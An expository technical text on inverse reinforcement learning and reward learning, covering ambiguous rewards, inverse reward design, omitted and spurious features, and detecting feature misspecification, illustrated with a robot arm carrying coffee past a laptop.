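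Shaping can cause another kind of failure when the learner stores a separate cost for each state and action. Suppose it assigns −10 to "raise" and +10 to "lower" at every height. This fits the demonstrations because these costs add up to the same total on every path between fixed endpoints. But if the lift mechanism jams and "raise" no longer moves the cup, the robot can reduce its total cost by 10 at every step by choosing "raise" forever. A feature that measures the actual change in height would avoid this, since it would be zero while the mechanism was jammed.

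Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that a learned reward is safe to reuse under every small change in dynamics and every level of the constraints only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the Lucas critique in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in people's behaviour under one government policy may not hold when the policy changes.

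### Choosing from the feasible set

The *feasible set* is the set of all rewards that fit the evidence. For the cup, it is the line θ_table − θ_laptop = 1. For the preference answers that Shi and Knox collect, it is a *polytope*, a flat-sided region of weight vectors.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they handle this set. Some use whichever member the algorithm happens to return, some guard against the worst member, and some average over the set. Suppose the designer knows that the laptop weight, w, is between 0 and 2. In the new kitchen, path X costs 1 + 5w and path Y costs 2 + 2w. An algorithm that returns the smallest weights uses (1, 0), so the robot takes X. A cautious robot takes Y, because X could cost up to 5 units more than Y, whereas Y could cost at most 1 unit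 more than X. Averaging over the range gives w = 1, so X costs 6, Y costs 4, and the robot again takes Y.

However, the average depends on the range. If w could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the average weights would be (1, 0) and the robot would take X. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common, supposedly neutral prior, which gives equal probability to every reward table with entries between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before any data arrive. They propose priors that favour none and derive a formula for the average reward under them. With a few hand-designed features, a designer can often choose a better prior than a neutral one. Hardly anyone wants coffee closer to a laptop, so the designer can rule out negative values of w, which is enough to change the robot's choice here.

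A designer can also measure how much the ambiguity matters before the robot moves. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) calculate the worst possible loss of the most cautious choice. In the new kitchen, with w between 0 and 2 and a single path to pick, that loss is 1. If that is too high, caution alone can't reduce it, and the designer has to collect more evidence.

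Imperfect demonstrations can also shrink the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. In one experiment, an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knows how to use only one portal. The loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the pooled behaviour, and nineteen of the twenty demonstrators ignore any given portal.

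The limits on the demonstrators' imperfection are hard to specify, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown. A constant reward is also consistent with every demonstrator, so they exclude it by choosing the feasible reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a deliberately poor policy.

### Inverse reward design

The same ambiguity affects rewards that people write by hand. A designer typically tries a reward in a few training environments and adjusts it until the robot behaves well. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that the result is evidence about what the designer wants in those environments, and that a robot shouldn't take it literally anywhere else. They assume that a designer with true weights w* is more likely to write down weights w̃ if those weights lead to good behaviour in training:

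P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature totals of a robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment, higher reward is better, and β measures the designer's skill. Computing the exact posterior would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation treats the robot's training behaviour as if it were β demonstrations and applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This approximation therefore cannot determine anything about the weights that demonstrations in the training environment would leave undetermined.

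"Inverse Reward Design" describes experiments in simulated grids called Lavaland. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and trains it on maps of dirt and grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer never considered. In the simplest version, the robot has a lava feature that is always zero in training, so any weight on it fits the training maps equally well. In another version, the robot has two sensors that give the same reading for every cell in training. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target, but the training maps don't determine how much weight to put on each sensor.

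The robot draws a sample of weight vectors from its posterior and takes the path with the highest reward under the worst of them. Some of the sampled vectors penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. The worst vector can be chosen for the whole path or for each step separately, and choosing it for each step proved more robust. With a small sample, there may be no single vector that assigns a low reward to every kind of terrain.

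Worst-case planning can choose a different path when the features' zero points move, even though the move doesn't change which path costs less under any particular weights. In the new kitchen, with w between 0 and 2, the worst-case costs are 11 for X and 6 for Y, so the robot takes Y. If both features are measured relative to X instead, X always costs 0 and Y costs 1 − 3w, which is at most 1, so the robot takes X. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average features from training, though they suspect this was because their training and test maps were so alike.

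In both simple versions, the robot entered lava less often than one that followed the designer's weights literally. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw sensor readings per cell instead of a lava feature, and the designer had fitted a linear reward to readings from the three familiar terrains. The robot still avoided lava, because weights that give the same rewards for dirt, grass and targets can give different rewards for lava's unfamiliar readings. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

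These experiments used simulated designers and maps small enough that the planning problem could be solved many times. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that people would like, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the setting of each demonstration. The reward is linear in known features. For each available setting, the learner estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a change in each combination of weights. It then picks the setting where behaviour responds most to the combinations it is least certain about. They prove that the remaining loss in a new setting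 has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from combinations of weights that matter in the new setting but don't affect behaviour in any available one, and only a wider choice of settings can reduce it.

In the first experiment, each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a pool of ten randomly generated settings and was then tested on 1,000 new settings. In one type of pool, all the settings differed from each other by similar amounts, while the other type included some near-duplicates and some unusual settings.

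| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied pool | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied pool |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses each setting | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each setting in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One setting, inferring a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One setting, copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing the settings helped most when the pool was uneven, because taking them in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The last two rows show that, with demonstrations from only one setting, the inferred reward did worse than copying in both pools. This does not fit the usual argument that a reward carries over to new situations better than a copied policy does. But Villin and colleagues gave the learner a separate feature for every state and action, which makes the reward most ambiguous. A learner with four well-chosen features would have much less ambiguity to resolve.

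In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes and needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking turns reached with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all reachable cells are worth the same.

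## What a missing or irrelevant feature does to the inferred weights

Demonstrations in more settings can determine the weights of the features on a designer's list, but they can't correct the list itself. If the list omits something the demonstrator cares about, the weights of the other features absorb part of its effect. A feature the demonstrator ignores can also get a nonzero weight because of chance patterns in the demonstrations.

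### Deleting the laptop feature

In the fitting example, the table and laptop totals are (1, 3) for path A, (2, 1) for path B and (4, 0) for path C, and lower totals are better. The demonstrator takes A on 20% of runs, B on 60% and C on 20%.

If the designer forgets the laptop, the learner has only the table totals of 1, 2 and 4, and one average to match. It looks for the θ that solves

(e^(−θ) + 2e^(−2θ) + 4e^(−4θ)) / (e^(−θ) + e^(−2θ) + e^(−4θ)) = 2.2

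and finds about 0.09.

| | Both features | Table feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Table weight | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| Predicted shares of A, B and C | 20%, 60%, 20% | 37%, 34%, 29% |
| Predicted average table total | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Predicted average laptop total | 1.2 | 1.46 |
| Lowest-cost path | B | A |

A robot that plans with the new weight always takes A, the path closest to the laptop. Under the two-feature weights, A costs 4.39, while the demonstrator's runs cost 3.74 on average.

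The table weight falls because the demonstrator often accepts a higher path to get away from the laptop. Someone with a table weight of 1.10 who didn't care about the laptop would take A on 73% of runs and have an average table total of 1.32, but the learner observes 2.2. Without a laptop feature, the learner can account for the extra height only by giving height a small weight. Deleting the table feature instead lowers the laptop weight to 0.09, and the robot takes C, the highest path.

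The fitted weight can also have the wrong sign. If the demonstrator's true weights were 1 for the table and 1.5 for the laptop, fitting the table weight alone would give −0.18, as though the demonstrator wanted the cup high up. In either case, more demonstrations in the same proportions don't help and only make a Bayesian learner more confident in the wrong value.

### Omitted-variable bias

Economists call this *omitted-variable bias*. For ordinary linear regression, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a formula for its size:

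fitted weight = true weight + omitted weight × slope

The slope is the average change in the omitted variable for each extra unit of the included one. Across A, B and C, the laptop total falls by 13/14 for each extra unit of the table total, so the formula gives 1.10 − 1.10 × 13/14, or about 0.08.

This is close to the maximum entropy estimate of 0.09, but the agreement is partly luck, because in the Boltzmann model the average feature totals change almost linearly with the weights only while the weights are small. For the demonstrator with weights of 1 and 1.5, the formula gives −0.39, which has the right sign but is about twice the size of the fitted −0.18.

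In linear regression, leaving out a variable does not bias the other coefficients if it is uncorrelated with them. In the Boltzmann model, leaving out an uncorrelated feature can still change the other weights. Suppose that on each run the demonstrator chooses between two paths, one of which is a unit better on the table feature. The laptop feature lowers that path's relative cost by 2 on half the runs and raises it by 2 on the other half. With a true table weight of 1, the demonstrator takes the path that is better on the table feature on 95% of the first kind of run and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. A learner with only the table feature fits a weight of ln(0.61/0.39), or 0.45.

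The weight shrinks because the model measures preferences relative to noise. A learner that can't explain the laptop's influence has to treat it as randomness, and a more random demonstrator gets smaller weights. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, gives an approximate formula for choices between two options. If θ₂ is the omitted weight and x₂ the omitted variable, the remaining weights shrink by a factor of

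1 / √(1 + θ₂² Var(x₂) / 3.29)

where 3.29 is the variance of the noise that the model assumes. In simulations where the omitted variable added as much variation as the noise, the formula predicts a factor of about 0.70, and Cramer found 0.66. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, report a similar loss for choices among many options. They simulated friendships among 50 people and then left out an influence unrelated to the others, and the remaining coefficients fell by about a fifth.

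*Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models* (Lee, 1980) shows that omitting a variable causes no bias if the omitted and included variables are independent among cases with the same outcome. Independence across the whole sample isn't enough.

Shrinkage alone does little damage to a robot's plans. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor has the same effect as changing β, and doesn't change the order of the paths. But someone may conclude from the small weights that the demonstrator is careless. Omitting a feature that is correlated with the others is more dangerous, because it changes the ratios between the weights and can reverse the order of the paths, as it did for A and B.

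*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which doctors give one treatment to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, a learner may mistakenly infer that the second treatment is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A system that planned with the inferred reward would give every patient the second treatment.

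In a cancer simulator, Benac and colleagues hid more and more of the patient's state from a learner with a neural-network reward. Its accuracy in predicting treatment decisions fell from 93.7% to 91.7%, and then to 87.9% when its only input was the elapsed time. The fall is small because treatment mostly followed a schedule. A designer who checked only the accuracy might not notice that every tumour measurement was missing.

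### How much a hidden feature can cost

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) examines how badly a learner can do if it matches the demonstrator on an incomplete set of features. The demonstrator's cost is θ·φ(s), with θ scaled to length 1. The learner receives A^L φ(s) instead of φ(s), where A^L is a fixed matrix that can drop features or combine several into one. In the cup example, removing the laptop feature makes A^L the single row (1, 0), which turns path A's feature values (1, 3) into 1.

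Two policies look the same to the learner if the difference v between their feature expectations satisfies A^L v = 0. The set of all such v is the *kernel* of A^L. The *teaching risk* is the largest difference in cost that a vector of length 1 in the kernel can hide:

ρ(A^L; θ) = max θ·v, over all v with A^L v = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The risk equals the length of the part of θ that lies in the kernel. Haug and colleagues define it for rewards, but changing the sign of θ doesn't change this length. A risk of 0 means that the hidden differences never affect the cost, and a risk of 1 means that nothing the learner receives affects the cost. With equal weights on the table and the laptop, θ is (0.71, 0.71), so deleting the laptop feature gives a risk of 0.71.

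Their Theorem 1 turns the risk into a guarantee. If a policy π matches the demonstrator closely on what the learner receives, so that ‖A^L(μ_dem − μ(π))‖ < ε, then

|θ·μ_dem − θ·μ(π)| < ε/σ(A^L) + ρ(A^L; θ) × diam μ(Π)

Here diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A^L) is the smallest factor by which A^L scales a vector perpendicular to the kernel. To prove the theorem, Haug and colleagues divide the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is shorter than ε/σ(A^L), and θ has length 1, so this part contributes less than ε/σ(A^L) to the cost difference. The part inside the kernel is no longer than diam μ(Π), so it contributes at most ρ diam μ(Π). If the learner receives all the features unchanged, the risk ρ is 0 and σ(A^L) is 1, so the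 bound reduces to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of ε.

The bound can be very loose. In the cup example, the one-feature model matches the average table total exactly, so ε can be as small as we like. Its average laptop total is too high by 0.26, which adds 0.71 × 0.26 = 0.18 to the average cost under the scaled weights. The theorem bounds this loss at 0.71 × 4.24 = 3.0, which is true but useless here because the best and worst paths differ by only 0.71.

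By Proposition 1, if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every nonzero weighting of the features the learner receives, so the learner cannot recognise it as optimal. Path B is an example. With only a table feature, a positive weight favours A and a negative weight favours C, so no nonzero weight makes B the best path.

The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, which is not the case for decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Their achievable sets have flat sides and corners, like triangle ABC, and a corner can be optimal for a range of weights. For a demonstrator with weights of 1 on the table and 0.1 on the laptop, the costs of A, B and C are 1.3, 2.1 and 4. A is the best path with or without the laptop feature, even though the teaching risk is 0.10. Omitting a feature can therefore be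 harmless even when the demonstrator gives it nonzero weight.

Theorem 2, whose proof doesn't need smoothness, shows that for some weighting of length 1 of the learner's features, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under that weighting by at most diam μ(Π) × ‖A^L‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²). Here ‖A^L‖ is the most that A^L can stretch a vector. The last factor is about 0.5 when the risk ρ is 0.45 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

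### When the best demonstration teaches badly

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. There is one feature per cell, so the rewards are also the weights, and the weight vector has length √2.5 before scaling. The teaching risk is the length of the vector of weights on the hidden cells, divided by √2.5.

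| Cells that the learner can detect | Weights on the hidden cells | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1, −0.5, 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 5 | −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.45 |

The best policy heads right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that detects only the centre cell can match only how often the demonstrator visits the centre. The mirror-image policy, which heads left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, visits the centre equally often but earns −0.75 per step, so the learner has no basis for choosing between the two policies.

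A more modest demonstrator could alternate between cells 3 and 4, earning 0.25 per step. The mirror image of that policy alternates between cells 2 and 3, so the worst outcome is −0.25 instead of −0.75. The average outcome doesn't improve, since a learner that picks between mirror images at random earns zero on average in both cases. The demonstrator also has to know which features the learner lacks, and a person guiding a robot arm usually doesn't know this.

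Teaching risk ignores what the dynamics allow, so it can also be well above zero when the learner loses nothing. If the learner detects every cell except cell 5, the risk is 0.63. But the agent is always in one of the five cells, so a learner that matches the visits to the other four also matches the visits to cell 5.

To test the measure, Haug and colleagues gave learners random matrices in a grid with 100 features. As the risk fell, the learners' performance varied less. Many learners did well even at high risk, especially when the discount factor was large, because an agent that cares about the distant future needs to find only one good region, even if far away. In another experiment, a simulated teacher added features one at a time from a random set of 70, always choosing the one that lowered the risk most. This worked much better than adding features at random, and almost as well as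 simulating the learner with every candidate feature, which took far longer.

To calculate the risk, the teacher has to know the true weights θ, which inverse reinforcement learning is meant to find. A designer who doesn't know them can still use the formula to calculate how much a forgotten feature would matter if its weight were, say, half that of the laptop feature.

### Weights that arise by chance

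An irrelevant feature should get a weight of zero. It usually does with enough data, but often doesn't with only a few demonstrations. For example, each of the three paths could have a left-hand and a right-hand version with the same table and laptop totals, and the designer could add a feature that is 1 on the right and 0 on the left. If a demonstrator who doesn't care about the side happens to go left in four of five runs, maximum entropy matches that frequency by giving the feature a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, which is more than the weight on the table or the laptop.

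Such accidents are common. Five fair coin tosses split four to one or five to zero 37.5% of the time. With five irrelevant features that vary independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets a weight of magnitude 1.39 or more. In the original kitchen the mistake is harmless, because the two sides are equally good. In a kitchen where the laptop stands on the left, the robot will accept up to 1.26 extra units of closeness to the laptop to avoid going right.

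The error shrinks with more data, typically to about 2/√n after n runs, or 0.2 after a hundred. This agrees with *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models*, which reports that superfluous variables don't stop the other coefficients from converging to their correct values, but that excluding relevant variables can change the coefficients. Before the estimates converge, superfluous variables make them less precise. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022) warns that adding irrelevant attributes to a route choice model can hide the effect of attributes that matter.

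Some correlations don't fade with more data because they come from how the data was collected. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a person who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a preference for red explains the answers perfectly. The robot may then pick a small red box over a large blue one. To prevent this, they ask for a reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box", and train the reward so that this reason accounts for the choice.

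An irrelevant feature can also stand in for a missing one. If the designer forgets the laptop but includes closeness to a lamp right beside it, the lamp totals for A, B and C are also 3, 1 and 0. The fit then gives the lamp a weight of 1.10 and predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly as long as nobody moves the laptop. The lamp's true weight is zero, so by the formula for omitted-variable bias, its whole fitted weight comes from the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports a similar mistake in features learned from corrections to a robot's path. In an ambiguous scene, every model tied the feature to the place where the laptop and cup had started rather than to the laptop itself.

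*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when a reward based on it fails after the starting states or dynamics change. By that definition, no test in the original kitchen can show that the lamp's correlation is spurious.

### Distractors and runaway behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when a robot optimises a reward that contains such mistakes. The three simulated tasks, each with a known true reward, were moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The learner fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The network's inputs included everything needed to infer the true reward, along with *distractors*, which had no effect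 on that reward.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the robots' failed behaviour above the behaviour of robots trained on the true reward, so the rewards were at fault, not the policy search. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The training data happened to contain slightly more states that combined high speed with high reward, so the network learned a small reward for speed. This hardly affected its predictions, because none of the arms in the data spun that fast. Once the robot was free to spin, the small reward per unit of speed added up to more than the reward for reaching the target.

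When Tien and colleagues removed the distractor features, the reaching robot improved greatly, and it did worse as they left more in. Removing them didn't help with feeding, because the problem there was a relevant feature expressed in the wrong form. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a low signed difference in position instead of a short distance. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

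In another test, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network. The success rate of the robot trained on the learned reward fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, although a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food either. The network had put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, and some on a joint angle and two components of the arm's action, all of which were irrelevant. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

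These experiments used preference comparisons and neural networks, so they don't show how often a linear cost fitted to demonstrations fails. Some of the failures are more likely than others to occur with a linear cost. If the designer specifies the distance from spoon to mouth as the feature, the cost can't use the signed difference instead. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, tens of thousands of comparisons should also leave little chance error in the weights. But a linear cost is fully vulnerable to features that can grow without limit. A weight of −0.01 on joint speed might change the cost by only 0.01 in the demonstrations, but it lowers the cost by 10 if the robot finds a way to spin a thousand times faster. Using features with an upper limit prevents this.

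### A short list or a long one

A short feature list risks leaving out something important, but a longer one makes it easier to fit coincidences in the demonstrations. The harm done by extra features varies between experiments. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) added useless features to a model of another agent's reward. The final score was −131.84 with two of them and −130.92 with five, a difference well within the variation between runs. Irrelevant inputs did much more damage in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026), which trained a neural network to copy a demonstrator's actions. With 100 demonstrations, the network's error rose from 0.5 to 7.4 as irrelevant inputs increased the size of the state from 8 numbers to 32. However, the network learned actions rather than a cost, and it had far more parameters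 to fit than a linear cost with 32 weights.

Leaving out detail and adding it can both cause problems in the same task. In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, supplied all the relevant low-level measurements and enlarged the network, but the robot still couldn't scratch. It improved greatly only when they added one high-level feature that recorded whether a scratch had succeeded. This result favours a few well-chosen features over a long list of raw measurements, provided someone knows which features to choose.

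The left-and-right example gives a rough idea of when an extra feature is worth including. Leaving out a feature with a true weight of w causes an error of w in that weight, however many demonstrations there are. Including it causes an error of about 2/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so including it is better on average once n is greater than about 4/w². That takes about 400 demonstrations for a weight of 0.1, but only a handful for a weight of 1. This estimate assumes the feature is unrelated to the others. If it is correlated with them, its weight takes more demonstrations to estimate, but leaving it out also distorts the other weights.

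A designer can limit the harm from extra features by using a prior that favours weights near zero or by masking the inputs that don't matter, but neither step can supply a missing feature. For a robot that carries hot coffee, this is a good reason to include distance to people even if the demonstrations contain little evidence about it. There is less reason to include joint speed, which probably matters little to the demonstrator and can rise far above any value in the demonstrations.

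## Detecting that the features cannot explain the behaviour

Suppose a demonstrator cares only about keeping the cup away from a person, who stands in a different place on each run. The learner has the table and laptop features from the fitting example, but no feature that measures distance to the person. Over 30 runs, paths A, B and C are each the farthest from the person ten times, so the demonstrator takes each path ten times.

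A Bayesian learner that assumes β = 1 compares three weight vectors of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), where the first weight is for the table and the second is for the laptop. All three are wrong, but Bayes' theorem still divides all the probability among them. After one run along each path, (0.71, 0.71) has 71% of the probability. After all 30 runs, it is about seven million times as probable as either of the others. The learner is practically certain that the demonstrator cares equally about the table and the laptop, even though a demonstrator with those weights would be expected to take path B in half the runs, and this one took it in a third.

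The winning vector is the one whose predictions come closest to the observed frequencies. Statisticians measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is how far the model's log-probability falls below that of the true frequencies, averaged over runs. Here it is 0.06 for (0.71, 0.71) and 0.58 for the other two. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general result that, for a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the closest one as data accumulate, even if none is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much larger sets of hypotheses. A confident posterior therefore shows only that one weighting fits the data better than the others on the list.

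### Inferring confidence along with the weights

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues detect when the whole feature list is inadequate by treating the rationality coefficient β as another unknown. If the features can't explain a demonstration, the demonstration looks nearly random under every weighting, so the learner infers a low β. They call β the robot's *situational confidence*.

The length of θ is fixed at 1 because a low β could otherwise just mean large weights, and β now represents their overall size. The weights of (1.10, 1.10) from the fitting example become (0.71, 0.71) with β = 1.55. When the designer left out the laptop feature, the table weight fell to 0.09, which becomes a weight of 1 with β = 0.09.

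The learner updates a joint belief b over both unknowns after each demonstration ξ:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) b(θ, β)

Suppose the learner starts with equal belief in every combination of the three weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. After the 30 runs above, it has about 98% of its belief on β values of 0.3 or less, and the most probable β is 0.01 for each weight vector. Its belief in (0.71, 0.71) is only about 40%, with about 30% on each of the other two. As β approaches zero, every weight vector predicts the same even split between paths, so the data can't distinguish them and the learner's belief in each stays near the prior.

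How the robot should respond depends on the task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask for clarification if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. A robot that receives occasional corrections could instead ignore the ones it can't explain. It could also keep minimising expected cost, in which case its plan mostly follows the prior when confidence is low.

No threshold suits every task, because β depends on the units of the features and on the alternatives in the comparison. Measuring the features in centimetres instead of metres would divide β by 100. Adding path D, which the demonstrator never takes, raised the fitted weights from 1.10 to 1.50 and would therefore raise β from 1.55 to 2.12. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few simulated trajectories, including some that the features can explain and some that they can't.

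### Twelve people and a coffee cup

For a real arm, the learner can neither list all the trajectories nor consider every weight vector. The algorithm for demonstrations therefore works with samples:

1. Draw random weight vectors of length 1, and use a trajectory optimiser to find a good path for each. Repeat until there are 1,500 paths.
2. List 19 weight vectors and nine values of β, which gives 171 combinations, and start with equal belief in each.
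3. For each demonstration and each combination, divide exp(−βθ·Φ) for the demonstration by the sum of the same expression over the 1,500 paths.
4. Multiply each belief by the result, and rescale the beliefs so that they add up to 1.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues concede that they have no theoretical justification for sampling paths this way, although it worked well in practice.

Twelve people were asked to guide a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The learner always had the same three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. Only the instructions and the starting position changed.

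| Instruction | Does a feature measure it? | One demonstration | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 people | Right weights, somewhat lower confidence |
| Keep away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Even lower confidence |
| Keep away from your body, from another starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop for some people, low confidence for others | Low confidence, leaning towards the laptop |
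| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Right weights, fairly high confidence |

The first two rows turned out as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had hoped. In the third, some people's paths around their own bodies also went around the laptop, so the laptop feature accounted for these paths in place of the missing feature, as the lamp did in the earlier example. No measure of fit could have detected this from one of those paths alone. Other people took a short route past the laptop, and their demonstrations lowered the pooled confidence.

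The low confidence in the fourth row was reasonable, though it looks like a false alarm. It came partly from the formula, which adds up the distance from the table at every step. The best possible path therefore drops to the table at once and then stays close to it, whereas most people lowered the cup gradually. The feature measured the right concern, but in a way that didn't match how people move.

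### Learning from a push

A person can also correct the robot during a task by pushing the arm. The robot estimates the trajectory that the person wanted by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. Let Φ_R be the feature totals of the planned path and Φ_D those of the bent one. The robot looks for new weights θ′ that maximise

−θ′·(Φ_D − Φ_R) − ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2α)

The first term favours weights that make the bent path cheaper than the planned one. The second keeps the new weights near the old ones, and α sets how far they may move. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

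θ′ = θ − α(Φ_D − Φ_R)

Suppose the arm plans to carry the cup 0.3 metres above the table, so the heights at its 21 waypoints add up to 6.3. Someone pushes the arm down to 0.2 metres, which lowers the total to 4.2. With α = 0.1, the table weight rises by 0.21, and the robot stays lower from then on.

Now suppose the cup is tilted, and the robot has a table feature but no feature for uprightness. The person twists the wrist to straighten the cup and happens to lift the arm by two centimetres on average. The table feature's total rises by 0.42, so its weight falls by 0.042. The robot then carries the cup higher but still tilted. When Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tried this on a real arm, successive pushes made the robot's path oscillate.

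*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the conference paper that they later extended, offers a way to recognise such a push: it is a poor way of achieving anything on the robot's list. To lift the cup by two centimetres, the person could have pushed gently upwards instead of wrestling with the wrist. The robot therefore compares the actual push u with the smallest push u\* that would have produced the same feature totals:

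β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of joints and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind effort. With k = 7 and λ = 1, a push with a squared size of 10 gives β̂ = 3.5 if the squared size of the smallest suitable push is 9, and β̂ = 0.39 if it is 1.

To find out which values of β̂ are suspicious, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 more people to push the arm once for a stated purpose, and then calculated β̂ with and without the matching feature. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. From these data the robot can estimate the probability p that its features explain a new push, and the update becomes

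θ′ = θ − αp(Φ_D − Φ_R)

With p = 0.1, the mistaken change to the table weight shrinks from 0.042 to about 0.004. The robot has to solve this equation numerically because p depends on the new weights as well as on β̂. People often change several features by accident, so the robot estimates β̂ separately for each one. Merker and colleagues also give each feature its own β, for demonstrations that contain little information about some features.

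### Did the smaller updates help?

Another 12 people tested the method in four tasks. In two, the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, then corrected the robot under both the ordinary update and the new one, without knowing how either worked.

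When the robot lacked the feature, the new update left its behaviour significantly closer to the desired path, as measured by feature totals (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). Neither measure differed significantly between the two updates when the robot had the feature, but the study had only 12 people and could have missed a modest loss of learning speed.

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new update (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task as they wanted or understood what they wanted. This makes sense, because the update stops a push meant to correct the tilt from spoiling the height but doesn't teach the robot about tilt. The test was also fairly easy, because the robot had learned to recognise unexplained pushes from people correcting similar features on the same arm. A designer with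 a new task would have to collect new examples.

### Noise and wrong models of behaviour

Low confidence shows that either something in the model is wrong or the demonstrator is erratic, but not which. More demonstrations sometimes help to separate the two. If the features are right and the demonstrator is clumsy, the errors average out and the learner's confidence in the weights rises, as it did for the table in the study. If the features omit something the demonstrator cares about, confidence stays low when the omission is unrelated to the listed features, but it can rise for the wrong weights when the omission is correlated with one of them.

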